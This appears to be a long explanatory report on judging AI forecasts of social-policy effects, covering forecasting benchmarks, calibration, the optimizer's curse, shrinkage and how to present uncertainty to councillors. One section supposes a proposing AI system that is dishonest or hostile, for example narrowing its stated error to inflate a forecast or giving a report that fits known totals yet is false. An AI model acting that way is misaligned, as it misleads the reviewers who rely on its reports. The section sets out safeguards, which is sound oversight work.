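A council's proposal may be harder to forecast than the trials in this test. Vivalt favoured registrations with detailed descriptions, and the models tended to forecast more accurately on longer ones, although this varied between models and sources. An AI system given only a paragraph about the befriending service, with nothing on how often callers ring or how the city recruits them, has less information to work from.

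The test also covers only outcomes that researchers reported, so the models' accuracy on the thousands of questions without a matching result is unknown. If researchers tend to leave out outcomes that an intervention didn't change, a model that overestimates the effects of interventions would appear more accurate than it is.

The 862 questions provide less evidence than 862 independent questions would, because they come from 21 papers and forecast errors for the same trial tend to be correlated. Of these questions, 611 come from three papers whose registrations included pilot findings. Vivalt gave each paper equal weight, so these three do not dominate the average, and without them GPT-6 Astra still beat the benchmark by 0.023 to 0.038. Poor forecasts for a few papers account for much of the total error. GPT-6 Astra's score stays between 0.018 and 0.022 when any single paper is left out,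 but a different set of 21 trials could have more surprising results.

The effect that a trial reports can differ from the true effect because of luck in who ends up in each group. Vivalt asked the models to allow for both this luck and uncertainty about the true effect, and the coverage figures concern reported effects. Suppose the city tests the calls on 200 residents, half of whom receive them. Luck alone would typically move the measured effect by about 0.28 points. If the AI system's 80% interval for the true effect is 0.00 to 0.60, its interval for the result of this small trial should be about −0.17 to 0.77. A reviewer who mistook the second interval for the first would think the service much riskier than it is. An intervention report should therefore state whether its interval describes the true effect or the result of a trial.

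### Human forecasters and earlier models

A reviewer who distrusts the AI system's forecast will probably replace it with a person's, but people's forecasts are also flawed. More than 4,700 people have taken part in the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers invite forecasts of their unpublished results. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyses 53,298 of these forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. People overestimated effects on average, though the average forecast was still a useful guide. Experts in the field were no more accurate than other forecasters, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

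*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) found that predictions by 640 professional behavioural scientists were no better, and often worse, than simple rules such as "behavioural interventions have no effect".

The best-known comparison between AI and people on this task used a much older model, GPT-4. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects. They had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond in each version of an experiment, and took the difference between versions as the forecast effect. The forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. An earlier draft, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using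 Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of effects. The correlation remained high for studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so leakage is unlikely to explain it.

But GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects, as people do. Its forecasts also correlated less well with the results of 15 "megastudies", which each test many interventions at once, though about as well as pooled expert forecasts did. The megastudies are probably the better guide for a city, because a year of telephone calls is very different from reading a message in a survey and answering a question straight afterwards.

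Some researchers conclude that models should only rank interventions, since a ranking can be right even if the model overestimates every effect. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that such rankings are less precise than they look, because a model may be able to tell good options from bad ones but not the first from the third. A ranking would not be enough for the befriending decision in any case. If the forecast were twice the true effect, the service's benefit would be £3.9 million rather than £7.8 million. That would still cover its cost but would be less than the exercise class's benefit of £6.3 million.

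Vivalt's slopes of 0.86 to 0.90 suggest that newer models exaggerate less. But Vivalt compared the models only with simple benchmarks, so the study does not show how much they would beat a good panel of human forecasters on field trials.

### A test on platform policy

One test gave people and a current model the same policy questions. Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, lets users attach fact-checking notes to posts, and it changed the rules for these notes five times between 2023 and 2025. One change introduced payments for approved notes. In *No Note Is an Island*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) asked four models and 12 people whether each change would be followed by an increase, a decrease or no real change in four measures of activity, such as the number of notes submitted. They asked separately about the first two weeks and about the second and third months, for a total of 40 questions.

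GPT-6 Astra answered 66.7% of the questions correctly, while the people averaged 50.0% and the other models scored between 39% and 53%. Random guessing would get about a third right. The models did much worse at forecasting daily activity. Simulations they helped set up produced smooth curves that missed most of the peaks and reversals, with correlations between −0.10 and 0.16.

GPT-6 Astra beat the people by about seven questions out of 40, and all the questions concerned five decisions by one company. All five decisions came before the model's knowledge cutoff in April 2026, so it might have read something about their consequences, though probably not the daily counts. Weibo had no control group, so Fan and colleagues compared activity with a statistical projection of what would have happened without the policies, and they do not claim that the policies caused the difference. The test is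 encouraging about predicting what happens after a policy, but it is weaker evidence about predicting what the policy causes.

### Where forecasts failed

In *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, Koyun (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 forecast 878 differences between treatment and comparison groups in registered clinical trials, first with the treatment described and then with it hidden. With the treatment described, the model's squared error was 57% lower than that of a benchmark that always forecast the average difference. It was still 46% lower with the treatment hidden, so most of the model's apparent skill came from information about the disease, the outcome, the patients and whether the comparison group received a placebo.

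This test is slightly unfair because the rest of a trial's description often reveals the treatment. A smaller model correctly guessed the type of hidden drug 45% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 also made some use of the treatment, since its forecast changed sign in 86% of cases when Koyun swapped the two groups.

A city could repeat the test in an hour by describing the residents, the outcome and the existing services to the AI system and asking for the effect of an unnamed new service. If the answer was still about 0.30 points, the original forecast would reflect what services for lonely people usually achieve. It would contain little information about telephone calls, and so would be little help in choosing between calls and a lunch club.

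Claude Sonnet 5's 90% intervals contained only 70% of the results, and those of two smaller models contained 58% to 63%. Claude Sonnet 5's forecasts were still more accurate when its intervals were narrower. In the quarter of cases where it gave the narrowest intervals, its average error was 3.9 percentage points, compared with 9.8 overall. Koyun could not rule out that the model had seen some of the results in training, in which case it would do worse on new trials.

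It is hard to say why these intervals were much too narrow when Vivalt's were about right, because the studies used different models, subjects and instructions. Vivalt told the models to allow for chance variation in the trial as well as doubt about the effect, whereas Koyun asked only for a 90% interval. Whatever the reason, good coverage on economics trials does not guarantee good coverage elsewhere.

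Overconfidence can greatly affect a decision. A 90% interval that contains only 70% of results implies errors about 1.6 times as large as the model estimated. If the AI system were equally overconfident about befriending, the chance of breaking even would fall from 78% to 69%, and the chance that the calls leave residents less satisfied would rise from 10% to 21%.

Forecasts based on simulated people can be wrong even when the simulated answers look realistic, which makes the errors harder to notice. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three small language models to simulate 59,508 participants in an experiment on climate messages across 62 countries. The simulated answers were nearly as close to the real ones as those from simple regressions. But the models' estimates of the average effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points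 on a 100-point scale, about twice the regressions' error of 4.3 to 4.4 points.

The errors were largest for what people did, as opposed to what they believed. Real participants' beliefs about the climate had little to do with whether they acted, but the two were much more closely connected in the models' simulated participants. When Li and Ji chose the prompt that gave the most lifelike answers, as someone without trial results naturally would, the error in the estimated effects grew in eight of nine cases. The three models were old by 2026, and larger ones may well do better. Still, an AI system could produce 2,000 convincing simulated residents and be wrong about how befriending calls would affect real ones.

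### Proposals unlike anything in the tests

People devised the interventions in all these tests. Researchers tend to try interventions that resemble earlier work, and these are easier to forecast. An AI system might propose a combination that nobody has tried, such as calls timed by a model of each resident's mood. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) found that models which predict behaviour from written descriptions of a task can fail badly under new conditions, sometimes predicting the reverse of the true relationship, and that standard checks miss the problem. The paper studied laboratory tasks, so its result suggests a risk for policy forecasts but doesn't estimate how often they would fail this way. A system that picks the intervention with the highest forecast out of ten also tends to pick one whose forecast is too high, and a test on trials that people selected doesn't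 measure this error.

AI forecasts of long-run effects are mostly untested. The Weibo questions stopped at 90 days, and researchers who insist on results newer than the model will have few twenty-year follow-ups to use. A model could also forecast a trial perfectly and miss the effects on a whole population, because most trials are small compared with the economy around them. A trial with 200 residents needs a handful of callers, but a national service might need thousands and could take them from care homes, making older people there worse off.

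Accuracy on measured outcomes also does not guarantee accuracy on welfare. The 36 papers in Vivalt's main sample include one on whether conversations with AI reduce loneliness, but many concern topics such as learning, job seeking and tax appeals. If a system correctly forecast that calls reduce loneliness, someone would still have to convert that effect into a change in life satisfaction, and an error in the conversion would not appear in the system's score.

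Forecasts of who gains from an intervention may be less accurate than forecasts of its average effect. *The AI interviewer* cites an attempt to reproduce 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, which recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. An interaction occurs when one factor changes the effect of another, for example, if calls help people who live alone more than couples.

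### What to record about past forecasts

The intervention report should have a short entry on the system's track record. The befriending service and all the details in this entry are invented.

| Field | Entry for the befriending forecast |
|---|---|
| Model and set-up | Version 3.2, knowledge to March 2026; same prompt as in the tests, but with web search switched on |
| Comparable past forecasts | 20 trials of social programmes published after March 2026; 3 concerned loneliness |
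| Error | Median 0.06 standard deviations; 0.08 for a benchmark that always forecast the average effect |
| Coverage | 14 of 20 reported results inside the 80% intervals, which were 0.35 standard deviations wide on average |
| Check of this forecast | June 2028, by the city's analysts, against applicants who did not receive calls |

The record should include the model version because GPT-5.1 had much worse coverage than the models that followed it. Settings can matter too. When Vivalt gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 less room to reason, their squared errors on the newest papers rose by about 9%. Tests have to block web search, even if the real forecast used it, because a system that can search may find the answer. The entry should mention such differences between the test and the real forecast.

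Developers replace models so often that a version may be obsolete before any of its own proposals produce results. Vivalt's method avoids this problem because anyone can test a new version on trials published since its training data ended. For GPT-6 Astra, 21 suitable papers were available within about half a year. If nobody has tested the system this way, the entry should be "none", and the reviewer could treat Vivalt's figures as a rough and probably optimistic guide.

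If 14 of 20 results fall within a system's 80% intervals, it is better to write "14 of 20" than "70%", because 20 forecasts are weak evidence of how well calibrated the system is. A system with perfectly calibrated 80% intervals would get 14 or fewer about 20% of the time, and one whose intervals covered only 60% of results would get 14 or more about 25% of the time. With 70 out of 100, a reviewer could be fairly sure that the intervals were too narrow. The count should be of separate trials, since twenty questions about one trial are closer to a single forecast than to twenty.

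Someone also has to choose which past forecasts count as comparable, and a vendor would be tempted to choose the accurate ones. A fair record would list every forecast of the relevant kind with its date, including those without results yet. There are only three trials about loneliness, so the befriending record also has to include forecasts about other social programmes. If the entry names those programmes, a reviewer can decide how relevant an error about school attendance is to a forecast about telephone calls.

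The check needs a method as well as a date, because surveying residents before and after the year of calls would not show what would have happened without the calls. If 2,400 residents applied and the city chose 2,000 of them by lot, the other 400 would show what happens without the service. The measured effect would still be uncertain by about 0.14 points in either direction, at 80% probability. A result of 0.20 would fit the forecast well, while a result of −0.20 would be strong evidence against it. Either result would become the first entry in the city's own record of how accurately the system forecasts the effects of befriending.

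## Why the option an AI recommends tends to be overrated

An AI system can make ten forecasts that are each right on average and still overestimate the value of the option it recommends. Chance makes some forecasts too high and others too low, and a forecast that is too high is more likely to rank highest. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it can be large.

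The proof is short. The forecast for the chosen option is at least as high as the forecast for the option that is truly best, because otherwise the system would have chosen that one instead. The forecast for the truly best option is right on average, and that option is at least as good as the chosen one. So, on average,

forecast for the chosen option ≥ true effect of the best option ≥ true effect of the chosen option.

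The two ends are equal only if the system picks the best option every time.

Suppose that all ten of the city's options in the invented befriending example would truly raise life satisfaction by 0.10 points, and that each forecast has a typical error of 0.234 points, as the AI system's interval implies. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected top forecast is

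0.10 + 1.54 × 0.234 = 0.46 points.

If each option costs £3 million and reaches 2,000 people, the winner would appear to have a net value of £9.0 million but would actually lose £0.4 million.

| Options searched | Expected top forecast, if every true effect is 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 |

With only three options, luck alone is enough to produce a forecast of 0.30. The exaggeration grows more and more slowly as options are added, but an AI system could search a thousand options in a day, while an official working by hand might compare five.

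The problem is smaller when options differ in true value, as real options do. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. If the gap between neighboring options equals the typical forecast error, the top forecast is too high by 0.54 of that error, compared with 0.85 when the options are equally good. With a gap twice as large, the figure is 0.21. The original paper reported this last figure as 0.05 because of a mistake in the simulation.

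The choice may still be sensible. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is in the estimate of what the choice is worth. If the ten true effects varied around 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the top option would have an expected forecast of 0.53 and an expected true effect of 0.22. The city would do better choosing it than picking at random, but on average it would get less than half the forecast effect.

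AI systems that select among their own proposals also tend to overrate the one they choose. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small language models rewrite their own instructions, score the rewrites on test questions and keep the best one if it beat the current version. When the models used 16 questions, their final scores were 13 to 20 percentage points higher than their accuracy on 600 questions not used in the selection. The difference fell to 1 to 5 points when they used 256 questions.

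Ranking options by forecast also favours the ones people know least about, because larger errors can move an option further up the list. The blogger titotal simulated this in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026) with 30 imaginary charities, half of them speculative. The two halves were equally good on average, but errors about the speculative charities were four times as large. A speculative charity came top 93% of the time, and a donor would have saved nearly twice as many lives by ignoring the speculative half. An AI system that ranks familiar services alongside untried combinations will tend to recommend the untried ones for the same reason.

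### Shrinking the forecast

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each forecast with what a reviewer would have expected before seeing it. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it moves the forecast towards the average of comparable cases:

adjusted effect = average + weight × (forecast − average)

weight = spread² ÷ (spread² + error²).

The average and the spread (a standard deviation) describe the true effects of comparable programmes, and the error is the forecast's typical error. If comparable programmes differ a lot and the forecast is precise, the weight is close to 1 and the adjustment hardly changes the forecast. If the forecast is noisy, most of its difference from the average is probably error.

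Say that comparable programmes raise life satisfaction by 0.10 points on average, with a spread of 0.15. These figures are invented too. Then

weight = 0.15² ÷ (0.15² + 0.234²) ≈ 0.29

adjusted effect = 0.10 + 0.29 × (0.30 − 0.10) ≈ 0.158 points.

| | Before shrinkage | After shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain in life satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.158 |
| 80% interval | 0.00 to 0.60 | 0.00 to 0.32 |
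| Net value at £13,000 per WELLBY | £4.8 million | £1.1 million |
| Chance that benefits exceed cost | 78% | 63% |

The interval narrows because the comparable programmes provide extra evidence. The chance that the calls leave residents less satisfied stays at about 10%, since the new forecast is lower but also less uncertain. At the Treasury's low value of £10,000 per WELLBY, the net value would be only about £0.2 million.

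The formula leaves out the number of options, although the exaggeration depends on it. The forecasts are right on average for programmes with a given true effect, so programmes with a true effect of 0.10 have forecasts that average 0.10. But a reviewer knows the forecast and not the true effect, and programmes with a forecast of 0.30 have true effects that average only 0.158. That average is the same whichever option has the highest forecast, so the reviewer does not need a further correction for the other nine.

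Shrinkage can change the ranking when some forecasts are noisier than others. The shrunk forecast of befriending's benefits is £4.1 million, against an unshrunk £6.3 million for the hypothetical falls-prevention exercise class. The city should shrink that forecast too. If comparable programmes have the same average and spread in money terms, the class would come first as long as its forecast had a weight above about 0.41, which is likely if good trials support it. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* applied a rough version of the method to GiveWell's top charities, and New Incentives fell from second place to fourth.

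### When a second correction is a mistake

This shrinkage is appropriate only if 0.30 is a raw estimate, drawn from evidence about befriending alone. If the AI system started from the average for comparable programmes and moved up to 0.30 because the evidence on befriending was good, it has already shrunk the estimate. Shrinking it again would wrongly reduce the net value by £3.7 million.

An intervention report must therefore state whether its forecast is raw or adjusted and, if adjusted, name the comparable programmes. Reviewers can partly check this against the system's track record. Raw estimates as noisy as those in the example would have a calibration slope of about 0.29, compared with 1 for properly adjusted estimates. Vivalt found slopes of 0.86 to 0.90 for recent models, which suggests those models already make most of the adjustment without being prompted.

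The AI system's interval, 0.00 to 0.60, is also wider than the results of comparable programmes would suggest. With an average of 0.10 and a spread of 0.15, about 80% of those programmes would have effects between −0.09 and 0.29, and evidence about befriending should narrow that range. Either the estimate does not take these programmes into account, or it rests on some reason to expect the effects of befriending to be harder to predict than theirs. A reviewer should ask which is true before accepting either column of the table.

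### Which programmes count as comparable

Someone has to choose the comparable programmes, and the choice can decide the result. The classes and figures below are invented.

| Comparison class | Average | Spread | Adjusted effect | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone services for older people | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 | −£0.7 million |
| All services for lonely people | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.16 | £1.1 million |
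| Social programmes that cities chose to renew | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 | £3.3 million |

Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explanation of Smith and Winkler's paper, raised this objection. One found it unclear what a reviewer should believe beforehand, and another suspected that the method replaces one set of doubtful estimates with another. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued in 2011 that estimates need this kind of adjustment but that people can rarely make it well with an explicit formula. He also thought that most formal attempts cut the estimates far too little.

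The objection is a good one, but it applies equally to leaving the forecast unadjusted. That gives the forecast a weight of 1, which is correct only if the spread is infinite, so that before seeing any evidence a reviewer would find a gain of 3 points as plausible as a gain of 0.1. Hardly anyone believes that about telephone calls. Shrinking a forecast too much also does harm. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which compares corrections for randomised experiments, warns that some are so conservative that managers may reject changes that would have helped.

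Some classes are also worse than others. Cities tend to renew programmes that seemed to work, so the third class in the table leaves out many failures. An organisation with enough past results can use them to estimate the average and the spread, as *SAGE* (2026) does for changes that an AI agent selected by testing several at a time. A city with few results could at least choose the class before it sees the forecast, and also show the answer for a second class.

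Councillors need to agree on whether services like this one usually achieve 0.10 points or something nearer 0.05. If the average is 0.10, befriending is worth its cost at any weight above about 0.08, so they don't need to agree on the spread.

### The Treasury's adjustment for optimism

British officials already have to correct for overrated proposals, using a simpler method. HM Treasury defines optimism bias as a proven tendency to be too hopeful about costs, benefits and timetables. Its Green Book tells officials to raise their estimates of cost and duration and lower their estimates of benefit, by percentages based on how wrong past forecasts for similar proposals were. Officials without such a record can use generic percentages.

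In HM Treasury's example, an unusual civil engineering project has an estimated cost of £100 million. The generic upper adjustment for such projects is 66%, so the appraisal uses a cost of £166 million. Officials can reduce the adjustment as they deal with specific risks. If they spend £10 million on preventing a problem that would have cost £30 million, the adjustment falls from £66 million to £36 million, and the total, including the £10 million, falls to £146 million.

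The method doesn't adjust for how noisy a particular forecast is or how far it stands above the rest. Its advantage is that the average error includes the effect of the optimizer's curse as well as ordinary wishful thinking. This is because a public body can usually compare forecasts with results only for proposals it approved, which are the ones that ranked highest. If the city's past social programmes had delivered 60% of their forecast benefits, the city could cut 0.30 to 0.18 without knowing why they fell short.

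That percentage would come from years when officials compared a handful of options, so it would probably be too small for an AI system that searched a thousand. The city should also avoid applying it on top of shrinkage, since both correct much of the same error.

### When the proposer gains from approval

We have assumed so far that the AI system is honest and that its errors are accidental. But a vendor may earn a fee for each proposal the city adopts, or a developer may have trained the system using data on which proposals reviewers accepted. The system might also have aims that nobody intended. If the same system writes the intervention report, it controls most of the information that a reviewer would use to detect dishonesty.

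Shrinkage does not protect against this, because it relies on the stated error. Suppose the system kept its forecast of 0.30 but gave an interval of 0.20 to 0.40. The weight would rise from 0.29 to 0.79 and the adjusted net value from £1.1 million to £3.7 million, without any new evidence about befriending. A reviewer should instead estimate the error from the system's record on past forecasts, preferably a record that someone else keeps.

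Checking a report against known facts has limits too. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers a hospital that knows a risky treatment works for 40% of patients. The hospital gives an AI system a fact about each patient that splits them into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how the treatment's success rate differs between the groups. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients the treatment helps. An honest system reports this, and the hospital treats 40 patients in every 100, all of whom benefit.

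A hostile system could report instead that the treatment works for two-thirds of the larger group and for nobody in the smaller one. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the hospital's records. The hospital would then treat the larger group, 60 of every 100 patients, and none of them would benefit.

Fudenberg and Liang's answer is to limit how many people the system's advice can affect. If the hospital gives the system a fact that singles out slightly under 20% of patients, an honest system can help at most 20 in every 100, and a hostile one can get at most 20 treated wrongly. When a wrong treatment does as much harm as a right one does good, the best policy in this example depends on the chance that the system is hostile:

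- below one-third, give it the more informative fact;
- between one-third and one-half, give it the limited one;
- above one-half, ignore it.

For treatments that work for fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of patients, the middle policy is never better than both others, and the hospital should trust the system if the chance is below one-half.

A city shouldn't use these thresholds, because the system in the model is either wholly loyal or wholly hostile and knows the truth about every patient. A vendor that wants a contract isn't trying to harm residents. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment and repeated decisions to later work. But their example shows that a report can fit every known total and still be false. It also supports approving the calls for a small group first, which limits the possible loss whatever the system's aims are. If the council started with 200 residents,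 at £1,500 each, it would risk £300,000 instead of £3 million.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that handing all decisions to an AI system requires near-perfect agreement on values, but handing over one type of decision can make sense even if the system is moderately misaligned, as long as it is accurate enough. For example, a council might reasonably take a vendor's advice on bus timetables but not on whether to renew the vendor's contract.

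### Independent estimates, rejected options and later checks

The most direct safeguard is to have someone else re-estimate the winning option's effect using evidence that was not used to choose it. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and the current instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the exaggeration of the gain on average, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. The fresh estimate should replace the old one, not be averaged with it. If all ten options truly have an effect of 0.10, the winner's first forecast averages 0.46 and a fresh one averages 0.10, so a city that took the mean of the two would keep half of the exaggeration.

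Making the second estimate independent is harder than it looks. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined the practice of using a predictive model to choose a policy and then using predictions again to estimate its benefit. They found it in 53 of 55 recent papers in one leading journal. When they simulated placing refugees in cities, with the simulation designed so that no rule could beat random placement, the method still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%.

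Accurate, well-calibrated models did not solve the problem, and neither did training one model to choose the policy and another, on separate data, to evaluate it. Two models of the same kind can share mistakes about people or places with little data, and a system searching for high predictions will find those mistakes. Real placement schemes may still work, and the developers of one have since established gains with a method that does not depend on such predictions. For the befriending service, a second language model that reads the same studies would be a weak check, much weaker than a pilot with a randomly chosen comparison group.

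Disclosing the rejected options takes less work. HM Treasury's model summary table gives a reason for rejecting each option. Officials judged one too risky even though its central net value, £60 million, is higher than the preferred option's £55 million. A reviewer who sees all ten forecasts can tell whether befriending won narrowly and whether the runner-up has better evidence. The report should also give the number of options the system considered before it settled on ten, because if it drafted a thousand, the list of ten hides most of the selection. A dishonest proposer could still pad the list with weak alternatives, so the city should keep its own log of the system's runs and add a few options of its own.

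Checking results later can't improve the current decision, but it builds the record that every other correction needs. It also gives the vendor a reason to forecast accurately, provided the vendor expects to be around when the results arrive. A city could strengthen that reason by holding back part of the vendor's fee and paying it according to how close the forecast was. However, the easiest way for the vendor to earn that money would be to propose services whose effects are small and already well known.

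## Conveying uncertainty to reviewers without technical training

A councillor can misread a forecast even when it is accurate and properly adjusted. If the AI system's forecast is right, the invented befriending service has a 78% chance of being worth its cost. An author could express that chance in an intervention report in several ways.

| Format | How the entry might read |
|---|---|
| Word | The service is likely to be worth its cost |
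| Number | There is a 78% chance that the service is worth its cost |
| Word with a fixed range | The service is likely (60% to 90%) to be worth its cost |
| Frequency | The service is worth its cost in 78 of 100 simulated outcomes |
| Graphic | Fifty dots, with 39 of them above the break-even line |

Experts tend to express uncertainty in words, although readers, on average, prefer numbers. In a study of tweets from the US National Weather Service, 99.9% of the forecasts that gave a probability gave it in words. Some experts doubt that the public can cope with numbers, and words are also easier to produce and harder to prove wrong.

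### Ranges and vague caveats

Officials sometimes leave out uncertainty because they expect people to trust them less for admitting it. The main test of this fear is *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which reports five experiments with 5,780 people.

In the first experiment, people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw either a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the number was 4.52 with the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Across the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15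 standard deviations and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the people behind the number hardly changed with the range, but fell by 0.21 standard deviations with the vague sentence.

The fourth experiment used figures on migration, a subject that divides British opinion. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but they reacted to the added uncertainty the same way as everyone else. The fifth ran on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Giving a range of 3.7% to 4.1% alongside the rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly less certain but had no detectable effect on trust.

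*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague caveat lowered it by 0.26. Only the caveat lowered trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

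An AI system's proposal depends on a forecast, and people might be more forgiving of doubt about the future than about the past. To test this, Kerr and colleagues gave 2,309 people in the UK either the average number of daily deaths in the past week or the number that modellers expected in the coming week. Including a range did not reduce trust in either figure, but including a vague caveat reduced trust in both.

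In these experiments, the numerical range gave the size of the uncertainty but the verbal caveat didn't, so people may have objected to the caveat's vagueness rather than to the use of words. A caveat that gives the size, such as "the true figure could be nearly twice as high", might do better than the ones tested.

High trust is also a poor goal on its own, because readers should trust a figure less when its range is wide. In the UK study, people who read that daily deaths could be from 371 to 1,081 rated the forecast as no more uncertain than did people who saw only the central figure of 591. In van der Bles and colleagues' second experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range made no clear difference to how uncertain the number seemed. Ranges may do little to reduce trust partly because many readers don't understand what they mean.

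One likely reason is that the readers had nothing to compare the ranges with. An interval of 0.00 to 0.60 points means little to a councillor who doesn't know the break-even value. The report could give both: "The expected gain is 0.30 points, with an 80% chance that it lies between 0.00 and 0.60. The service is worth its cost if the gain is at least 0.115 points." Nobody seems to have tested whether this helps, but it adds only one sentence to the report.

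In the third experiment, people thought "an estimated 116,000" was as certain as plain "116,000", so the word "estimated" is close to useless as a warning. People trusted the number less when the uncertainty was written as "±99,000" or when they saw a range without a central figure, but not when they saw a central figure followed by its range. The ± sign did no detectable harm in the fourth experiment, so the case against it is weak, but a central figure with its range is at least as good, and readers don't have to calculate the range themselves.

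### Words with fixed ranges

People interpret words like "likely" as very different probabilities, so some organisations define them in advance. NATO uses "likely" for a chance of 60% to 90% and "unlikely" for 10% to 40%, but it is difficult to get readers to use the scale.

In one experiment, about 1,200 adults in Canada and the United States saw NATO's probability scale, in some cases without its numbers, and then read an invented intelligence assessment about civilians in danger. The assessment gave the probability as a word, as a range, or as a word followed by a range. Among people who saw only a word, the median estimate was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". People who saw a range distinguished the two much better, and adding the word made no difference. The assessment concerned the chance that half of the civilians would survive or die, which may have prompted some people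 to answer 50%, but the groups who saw a range read the same scenario.

Earlier studies of climate forecasts had similar results. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested how readers understood sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, which has its own scale for probability terms. Readers understood the terms better when the sentence included the numbers, as in "very likely (90% chance or greater)", than when the numbers were in a separate table. A later study covering 24 countries found the same. In *Verbal Probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and Wills compared four ways of pairing words with the US intelligence community's scale in an experiment with 924 people, and putting the number in the sentence again worked best.

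Adding a verbal label to a numerical probability tells readers little and can mislead them. Knapp, Gardner and Woolf (2016) tested descriptions of the side effects of a cancer treatment. People overestimated the risks when they saw only a phrase such as "up to 1 in 10", and overestimated them far more when the word "common" came first. A scale of words is still useful in meetings, where people talk in words anyway, but a written report should always include the number.

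### "Unlikely" and "a small chance"

Two phrases can express the same probability but draw a reader's attention to different things. "It is unlikely that the calls will make residents less satisfied" draws attention to the reasons they won't, while "There is a small chance that the calls will make residents less satisfied" draws attention to the possibility that they will.

*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments on this difference, with 4,150 people. In the first, people looked at an IPCC graph of projected sea level rise and completed a sentence with an amount of their choice. When the sentence began "It is unlikely that", 61% chose an amount outside the whole range of the projections, compared with 21% when it began "There is a small probability that".

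People attached similar numbers to both phrases, averaging about 19% for "unlikely" and 15% for "a small probability". More than nine in ten answers for each phrase fell within the IPCC's own definition of "unlikely". Misreading the graph was not the cause either. Among the 418 of 481 people in the second experiment who answered every question about their graph correctly, 61% of those who saw "unlikely" chose an amount outside the range, compared with 8% of those who saw "a small possibility". Juanchich and colleagues report that people also thought scientists agreed less about an outcome when the wording was negative.

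The word "unlikely" can make a reviewer think that experts have dismissed a real risk. Positive phrases, such as "a small chance", draw attention to the possibility that something will happen, while negative ones, such as "unlikely", draw attention to the possibility that it won't. There is some evidence that this difference affects decisions. In a role-playing experiment, people who read positive phrases were less likely to skip a precaution they needed, even though participants considered negative phrases more useful for deciding. A 10% chance that residents end up less satisfied is therefore better described with a positive phrase, or simply as "a 10% chance".

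Negative wording can also make success sound more probable. In older studies, the average probabilities people assign to "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, when one might expect 100%. If a report replaces "the service is likely to pay for itself" with "the service is unlikely to lose money", the implied chance of success rises by 15 percentage points, although the forecast is the same. An author who wanted approval could choose the second wording without saying anything false.

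### Frequencies and graphics

A frequency expresses a probability as a count, such as "3 out of 10" instead of "30%". *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides et al., 2025) cites research in which using frequencies, and giving absolute rates instead of relative ones, helped people who are less comfortable with numbers. Suppose the befriending service cut from 2% to 1% the share of its residents who never speak to anyone. "20 fewer people out of 2,000" would give reviewers a much better idea of what the city would get than "the service halved this kind of isolation", though both are true.

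Some of the best evidence for frequencies comes from a harder task, in which Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) gave doctors the accuracy of a medical test and asked how likely a patient with a positive result was to have the disease. The doctors solved 10% of these problems when the information was given as percentages and 46% when it was given as counts of patients. Counts help there because the doctor can see which patients to compare. A council deciding on one service has no such group to picture, so its members may wonder what the 100 in "78 out of 100" refers to. Frequencies are therefore better suited to statements about residents than to the chance that the whole proposal succeeds.

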